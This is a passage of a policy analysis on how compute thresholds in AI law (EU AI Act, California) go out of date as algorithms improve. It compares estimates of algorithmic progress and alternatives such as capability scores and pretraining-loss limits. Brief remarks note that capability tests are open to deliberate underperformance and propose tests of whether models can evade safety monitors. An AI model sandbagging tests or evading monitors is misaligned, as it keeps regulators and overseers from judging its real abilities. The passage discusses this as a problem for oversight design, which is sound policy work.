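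Even if a legislature keeps the threshold fixed, its policy therefore changes as algorithms improve. At first, a threshold of 10^26 is right if scrutinizing a dangerous model prevents harm worth about 21 times the cost of the scrutiny. Two years later, it is right only if the harm prevented is worth about twice the cost.

The formula assumes that g is the same at every scale and that an ability stays equally dangerous over time, but there are good reasons to doubt both.

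### Estimating g from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as a model's parameters and training tokens increase. They multiplied both by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a newer model counts as if it were larger and trained on more text. To estimate how quickly these factors grew, they fitted the equation to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' losses on standard collections of text.

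The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining.

One weakness of the equation is that it treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. The companies with the most compute often have the best methods too, so the effects of compute and methods are hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, describes researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower. The article also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated with updated data.

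### Gains that depend on scale

Another approach is to rebuild old models and measure what each improvement contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total gain to less than 100-fold. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

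Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

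For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, the efficiency gain over the whole period was about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the required compute takes more than eight years to fall tenfold, compared with about three years at 2.1-fold a year. If future gains also depend on scale, developers with small training budgets will reach dangerous capabilities later than the drift formula predicts.

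The choice of baseline matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but does not grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old invention that becomes more useful with scale can be mistaken for a steady supply of new ones.

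The right baseline for a threshold is a model trained with current methods, because such models determine C0. If developers stopped finding improvements today, C0 would not change, even though researchers could keep measuring rapid progress relative to the LSTM.

The estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. The study also left out reasoning models and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI points out that gains from scale cannot easily explain why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the more likely cause.

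*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports that view. It compares model designs from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo-2, and datasets from a 2019 collection of web pages popular on Reddit to larger, more carefully filtered collections from 2025. Taken at face value, the result means that better data improved pretraining more than better model designs did. Some of the newer collections are public, so a small developer can benefit from them without a large training run.

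### Newer estimates

Estimates that include more recent models are often higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests into one measure of capability. They estimated how much capability rises with compute alone from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method. They attributed any further improvement at the frontier to algorithmic progress. Their central estimate of that progress is sixfold a year, but the results from the three families ranged from fourfold to twentyfold, with intervals spanning 1 to 50.

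MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on an average with subjective weights. The post's forecast for the following year was a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

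Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls. It includes reductions from distillation and post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. That makes it the better guide to how many dangerous models a threshold will miss, because an ability copied from a stronger model can do as much harm as one developed from scratch.

The method can produce absurd results when there are few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with around a fifth of the compute, by the figures then available. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thinks the 60× estimate is too high but that threefold a year is too low for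 catch-up progress.

Across the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which models one follows. Improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. Over the two and a half years they studied, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

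Two estimates from 2026 are lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main one of the four is for the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut running costs about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Running costs affect how many people can afford to use a dangerous model, but they don't determine whether its training compute exceeds a legal threshold.

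The table shows what each rate would mean if it applied to training. The last column uses the earlier example of a duty with a cost ratio of 1%, for which the right threshold today is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | g per year | Years for a tenfold fall | Right threshold in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
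| Tadepalli, mainly running costs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 | 0.8 | 7.3 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, highest calculation | 60 | 0.6 | 8.2 × 10^21 |

The highest threshold in the last column is about 1,400 times the lowest. Even at the slowest rate, the right threshold falls by more than half in two years.

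This uncertainty also makes effective compute hard to use in a law. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress has an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. At those rates, a regulator calculating a model's effective compute after two years would have to multiply its raw compute by somewhere between 4 and 2,500. By contrast, the developer can usually count raw compute to within 30%.

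### Growing training budgets

Developers have also been spending more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5 and higher spending a factor of about 2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about fivefold a year. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing, not all of it for training, between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

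If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, its largest model will go from 10^25 FLOP to more than 10^26 in about 20 months. Even a developer that never raises its spending moves towards the threshold as hardware gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $7 million in 2024, and the same run would cost about $3 million by 2026.

The compute used in the largest known training run has grown somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years after GPT-4, took about 47 times as much compute to train, which is threefold growth a year. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP was once about five times the leading model's estimated compute and is now about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's. If the largest runs keep growing threefold a year, the threshold will be about an 85th of the largest run's compute by September 2028. Kumar and Manning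 forecast that the number of models above the threshold will more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

Many of those models will be unremarkable for their time but still capable by today's standards. At g = 3, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in September 2028 would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the amount GPT-6 Astra used. Whether a law should still single out such a model depends on whether GPT-6 Astra's current capabilities will still be dangerous in 2028.

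### Who gets an ability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model, which benefits large and small developers alike.

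If all developers get the same algorithmic improvements, those with the most compute stay ahead and are likely to be the first to produce a model with a new dangerous ability. Others will follow as the cost falls. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The delay before others catch up gives governments time to learn about the ability and prepare for it.

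The length of that delay depends on g. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and a smaller developer can afford 10^25. If the smaller developer's spending stays the same, cheaper hardware increases its compute 1.5-fold a year. At g = 1.6, it needs just over five years to match the leader's present model. At g = 3, it needs about three years, and at g = 10, less than two.

In practice, followers have sometimes caught up much faster. Britain's AISI judged GLM-5.2 to be only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Some followers have large budgets, and they can train their models on the leaders' outputs. Pilz and colleagues also note that a leader can end the delay at once by publishing its model's weights, since anyone can then use the model without paying to train it.

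A leader's advantage may also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the largest developers with someone who has a constant budget of $1,000. It finds that the difference in loss first widens and then narrows, and it attributes the narrowing to diminishing returns. Loss cannot fall below a minimum set by the unpredictability of text, so as the small developer approaches that minimum, even an enormous budget can buy only a slightly lower loss.

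A small difference in loss could still matter, because slightly better accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. The results of Mertens and colleagues also suggest that the leaders kept an advantage, at least up to early 2025. Growth in compute could account for all of the improvement in the best scores, while efficiency gains mattered most for getting smaller models to match older ones.

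If the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling, no compute threshold will work indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose such a card performs 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a year of training on the card would be enough after about nine and a half years at g = 3 (the requirement falls threefold each year), or four and a half at g = 10. It would take longer if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

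### Whether the threshold should fall or rise

*The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Ansari notes their recommendation and points out that the threshold has stayed fixed while frontier training compute doubled about every six months. The same facts about algorithms and budgets can support both recommendations, because each depends on a different idea of what makes a model dangerous.

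One more term in the drift formula shows why. Suppose that better defences allow society to cope with d times as much effective compute each year. The right threshold after t years is then:

C(t) = C0 × (d/g)^t

If defences do not improve, d is 1 and the threshold falls as before. At g = 3, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If defences improve as fast as algorithms, d equals g and the threshold should stay at 10^26 FLOP.

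If a model is dangerous only when it is close to the frontier, because defenders have not yet seen what it can do, the threshold should rise. Effective compute at the frontier grows through both larger compute budgets and better algorithms. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year and g = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so d is 12. The right threshold then rises by a factor of d/g, or fourfold, each year, from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP after two years.

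Different dangers probably have different values of d. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders with more advanced models could find security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them, which would make d fairly high for hacking. They think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. People do not become less vulnerable to a virus just because a better model exists, and vaccines and protective equipment take time to produce, so d may be close to 1.

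A fixed threshold can therefore be too high for some models and too low for others at the same time. In 2028, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that can help a novice make a biological weapon, while covering a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP whose hacking skills are no longer a concern. Raising the threshold could exempt the second model but would still miss the first. Lowering it enough to cover the first would also bring in many more models like the second.

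Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise a threshold. Tests may show that the models just above it pose little risk, which lowers p in the earlier condition, p(C) > k/h. As compute becomes cheaper, the threshold also covers developers with fewer resources, for whom the duties are a heavier burden, and the regulator has more models to oversee. Both effects raise k. None of these reasons makes a dangerous model safer, so they support raising the threshold for burdensome duties more strongly than for a simple reporting requirement.

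### When AI does more of the research

All these calculations treat g as constant. It could rise if AI systems take over much of the work of finding better algorithms, since each improvement would also make the systems doing the research more productive. If g were 3 in the first year and 10 in the second, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 30-fold in two years instead of 9-fold.

Tadepalli models the conditions under which such a process could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. AI systems would have to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to produce more research with the same compute. The second condition is harder to meet. Later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones, so efficiency would have to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles.

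In Tadepalli's data, research staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency gains accelerated in 49% of simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. They accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. So g matters for predicting both how far the right threshold will move and whether the movement will speed up.

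The model omits limits on training compute and on the compute used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the available training compute caps the capability gains from better algorithms, so even a sudden leap in algorithms would achieve little until developers could train larger models. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that millions of virtual researchers might still be slow if they could not divide up their work and combine the results.

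Other evidence suggests that much useful research needs little compute. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers created about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. But Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in larger ones, and that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research.

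AI systems are doing more research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Neither result measures g, because a developer can write much more code without finding better ways to train models.

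Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and are a simpler explanation than automated research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that it is too early to tell whether Claude Mythos marked another acceleration in 2026. The model may have improved so much because of an unusually large increase in training compute rather than algorithmic progress.

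Detecting a real change in g will be difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested a method on simulated data. It could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. A regulator would still have to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, which requires compute figures that many developers keep secret.

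The kind of progress matters as well as its speed. If automated research mainly finds methods that work best in very large training runs, the first models to benefit will already be above the threshold. If it finds better data or post-training that needs less compute, small models will improve too, and dangerous ones could appear below the threshold long before anyone tracking frontier compute would expect them.

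## When and how to move a threshold

A threshold that is right this year may be wrong in two years, because algorithms, budgets and defences all change. Europe and California have both assigned officials to review their thresholds, but neither law specifies what finding should lead to a change.

### The powers to revise 10^25 and 10^26

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission is supposed to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". That wording could justify lowering the threshold, because better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, or raising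 it to keep pace with the largest runs. Ansari notes that the article contains no formula for adjusting the number.

Two outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, propose different changes. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that increase would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Hobbhahn and colleagues would rely on general test scores instead. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. If it misses a model, the Commission can leave the threshold where it is and designate that model individually, based on its size, training data, test results or number of business users.

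California's review is due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The state's Department of Technology has to consider three definitions separately: "frontier model" (which contains the 10^26 figure), "frontier developer", and "large frontier developer" (which contains the $500 million revenue test). The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

Unfortunately, the California Department of Technology accepted public comments for its review only until 1 June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. The department can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. From January 2027 it will also have yearly reports from the Attorney General on what whistleblowers at AI companies have told the state. These reports will be anonymised and aggregated,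 according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

The department also has to align its definitions with any that Congress adopts, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of the state's law. This requirement could matter more than any evidence about risk. If Congress passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26, California would have a legal reason to keep the same number, even if its own tests supported a lower one.

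### What to measure each year

A review should start with the models closest to the threshold and compare the share that are dangerous with k/h, the cost of scrutinising a model divided by the harm that scrutiny averts if the model is dangerous. The regulator needs developers' test results for models above the threshold and its own random sample of models below it. Other measurements help it understand why the shares have changed and how they are likely to change next.

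| Measurement | Reason to lower the threshold | Reason to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models near the threshold | More than k/h of those just below | Less than k/h of those just above |
| Least compute used to reach a fixed dangerous ability | It has fallen | It is well above the threshold |
| Defences against that ability | They have weakened | They now stop most attacks that use it |
| Cost of scrutiny | Tests have become cheaper | Tests cost more, or smaller firms have to pay for them |
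| Effect of scrutiny | Tests often lead developers to add safeguards | Tests rarely change anything, even when done well |

The table omits the number of covered models because that number affects staffing rather than risk. An incident belongs in the review only if someone can find out how much compute was used to train the model involved.

Regulators should give direct test results more weight than forecasts based on algorithmic progress, but they will rarely have many results. Suppose k/h is 10%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the models just above the threshold are dangerous, a regulator would have to test 29 and find them all harmless. Finding four dangerous models in a sample of 12 just below the threshold would be similarly strong evidence for lowering it. Finding three would be weaker evidence, because a sample of 12 would contain at least three dangerous models about 11%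 of the time even if the true share were 10%.

A regulator should also require stronger evidence for raising a threshold than for lowering one that triggers only a duty that is easy to meet. Once a threshold rises, developers of the exempted models stop sending test results, so the regulator should keep testing a few of those models each year.

Some events should prompt a review of the threshold before the next scheduled one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors combine periodic assessments with reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and that an audit's conclusions lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A legislature could treat a threshold the same way. If officials chose 10^26 on the assumption that no model below it could write working software attacks, one confirmed exception should start a review.

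Moving the threshold will not help if compute stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones. To check this, a regulator can pair every dangerous model with every harmless one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the dangerous model used more compute. The result is 100% if compute separates them perfectly and about 50% if it doesn't separate them at all. In the earlier example of 60 models, it is 74% if pairs on the same side of the threshold count as half. A regulator should look for a replacement if the figure stays close to 50% for two reviews in a row, or if another affordable test does clearly better on the same models.

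In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that this could happen as developers turned from larger pretraining runs to reasoning at inference. Even if compute still predicted danger, it could become impractical as a test if the right threshold fell so low that nobody could monitor all the training runs above it. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure will make this problem arrive sooner for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

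### Five ways to update the number

A legislature can leave each change to officials or write a rule that moves the threshold automatically. The table compares five methods. The rules that produce a number all start from about 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. The figures for December 2028 assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the compute used in training runs of all sizes triples each year.

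| Method | Threshold in December 2028 | Risk it tracks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials revise a fixed number | 10^26 until they act | Whatever officials judge important | They act late or give way to lobbying |
| The number falls with measured efficiency | 1.1 × 10^25 | Abilities that stay dangerous | Nobody can measure efficiency well |
| A tenth of the largest model's compute | 8.5 × 10^26 | New abilities at the largest scale | One huge run exempts other models |
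| The top 10% of recent models by compute | 9 × 10^26 | The same, across more developers | The share covered ignores how many are dangerous |
| Within a year of when a capability was first reached | No FLOP figure | Abilities that defenders have not had time to prepare for | Some dangers last longer than a year |

The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest, although both come from the same assumptions about technology. Choosing a method therefore settles much of the argument about risk in advance.

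A rule based on measured efficiency sets the threshold with the drift formula, C0/g^t. It suits lasting dangers in principle, but published estimates of g range from 1.6 to 60 a year. Even if g is between 1.6 and 10, the threshold for December 2028 could be anywhere from 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have good reason to dispute the estimate in court, and most of the data that could settle the dispute would be their secrets.

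A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest model's training compute is easier to calculate if developers disclose their totals. At a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a rival trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and GPT-6 Astra would become exempt, although it would be no less dangerous. The rule would also exempt developers who matched the largest model's capabilities with a twentieth of the compute.

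A percentile is less sensitive to one enormous run, but someone has to decide which models to count. A rule that covers the top 10% of 200 recent models covers 20. If developers then release another 200 small models, it covers 40, and the threshold falls for reasons unrelated to danger. Erben and colleagues suggest covering a fixed number of models, which avoids this problem.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition can cover models that a compute threshold misses. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, Kimi K2.5 was about five months behind GPT-5.2 Pro when it came out. A one-year rule would have covered it, although its training compute is below both legal thresholds.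 The rule would stop covering a model once it fell more than a year behind the frontier, which is reasonable only if society can defend itself by then. Defenses against hacking are more likely to be ready in time than defenses against biological weapons.

### Giving developers notice

Developers need to know their duties before they commit millions of dollars to a training run, and with a fixed threshold they can. Under the margin and percentile rules, one company's duties depend on training runs that its competitors are keeping secret.

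A regulator can make any of these rules more predictable by announcing one threshold a year, six months before it takes effect, and applying it only to runs that start after that date. This makes the threshold somewhat less accurate. If g is 3, the right threshold falls by a factor of 1.7 during the notice period and by a factor of 5.2 by the end of the year in which the announced threshold applies. The regulator can reduce the error by announcing a third of today's right value, which would be correct in the middle of that year. The threshold is then 1.7 times too low at the start of the year and 1.7 times too high at the end, a modest error compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. But if g turned out to be 10, the same threshold would be more than ten times too high by the end of the year.

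Officials could also depart from the announced number in an emergency, as the Commission can when it designates a single model. That keeps the general rule stable and surprises only a few developers.

### Revenue and research spending

A law can also select developers by their revenue or spending, instead of selecting models. A developer usually knows both figures well before it trains a model, and accountants can check them, so these measures do well on California's criteria of early notice, simplicity and verification by outsiders. They are also a reasonable guide to which developers can afford a testing team.

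Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a well-funded laboratory with no products may have no revenue. Research spending is more informative because it includes the experiments and failed runs that a training-compute total mostly leaves out. A spending threshold like the $1 billion over three years in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have covered Anthropic in 2026, even if each of its models had used little compute.

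A developer threshold can still miss a small company that distils a dangerous ability from another firm's model, because that company may have little revenue and a small research budget. What counts as AI research is also debatable, and a company could divide its spending among partners. California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own to prevent this kind of splitting. A developer threshold used alone would also cover every minor model that a large company makes. It works better as a second condition that decides which developers must meet the more expensive duties.

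### Capability scores

Testing is the most direct substitute for compute as a measure, since it measures what models can do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wants rules to consider models' abilities and how fast AI is accelerating AI research, as well as the size of a training run.

Capability tests come too late for planning, are open to deliberate underperformance, and stop distinguishing between the best models as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are getting harder to measure. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a regulator needs a harder test and has to work out which score on it matches the old threshold. A wrong match would unintentionally raise or lower the threshold.

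Under a fixed capability score, a model that reaches the same ability through a more efficient training method gets the same score and the same duties. The number of covered models will still grow each year as more developers reach that score.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated another measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to compare their models and to agree on limits. He believes that better prediction of text is the main source of surprising new abilities.

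To calculate the loss, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability, p, that the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

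OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, links losses below 0.8 to the first transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his proposal that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

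This would be a voluntary limit on development. A law could use the same measurement for the milder purpose of deciding which models need testing. In either role, loss would capture much of the progress that makes compute thresholds go out of date, because a more efficient pretraining method lowers a model's loss without raising its compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment making this point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus.

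Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 1,200 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses are 0.92 and 0.67, so only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, as long as everyone uses the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared collection of text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

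Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, a point Larsen and colleagues also list. If the unpredictability of text set a floor of 0.6, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the error a model could still eliminate. If the floor were 0.3, the same cut would remove only 15%. The likely gain in ability, and therefore the right threshold, could be very different in the two cases.

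### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. He published Anthropic's loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measured loss on its own text, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

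Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
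| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At the frontier's recent pace, a gain that large would take more than a year and a half. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain at nearly constant loss, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3, 142.7 and 147.1, are close to Anthropic's scores for the same models, so the result does not depend on a private index.

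A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator therefore has good reason to examine a model with low loss, but only weak reason to ignore one because its loss is high.

A loss threshold would have missed most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025 but registered much of what happened in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from something other than lower loss. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell quickly. The blog also mentions two doubts about the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text, possibly without correcting for the change, and it measured the losses on a small amount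 of text.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have continued under a cap. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on other text. This weakens the objection, which he traces to Toby Ord, that OpenAI's curve partly reflects a growing focus on code.

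Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers directly to the leading closed models. If a cap stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would also put more effort into everything else, and the share of progress that escaped the cap would probably grow. His estimate still suggests that a loss threshold for scrutiny would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, though it would need regular revision.

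Kaplan also objects to the incentives a limit on loss would create. It would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, perhaps by applying more of it to smaller pretrained models, and he considers reinforcement learning harder to align. Companies could also improve their training methods while they waited for the limit to rise, then leap ahead when it did. Larsen and colleagues share the second concern and add that spies could steal the unused methods.

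Outright cheating is also possible. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, though perhaps not a subtler one. They would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability appears. They would also need access to the base model from before reinforcement learning, which customers never see.

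Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour Pachocki's proposal, because an incomplete limit would still slow development and companies could add to it later. Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Kaplan gives convincing evidence that loss alone is a bad test, but not that loss shouldn't be used alongside other measures, which is close to what Pachocki proposed.

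### What a combined test gains and costs

A law that combines two tests can cover models that meet either condition or only models that meet both. In an invented example, a compute threshold covers 15 of 25 dangerous models and 10 of 100 harmless ones, while a capability score covers 20 of each. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a law that covers models meeting either condition would cover 23 dangerous models and 28 harmless ones. A law that requires both would cover only 12 dangerous models and two harmless ones.

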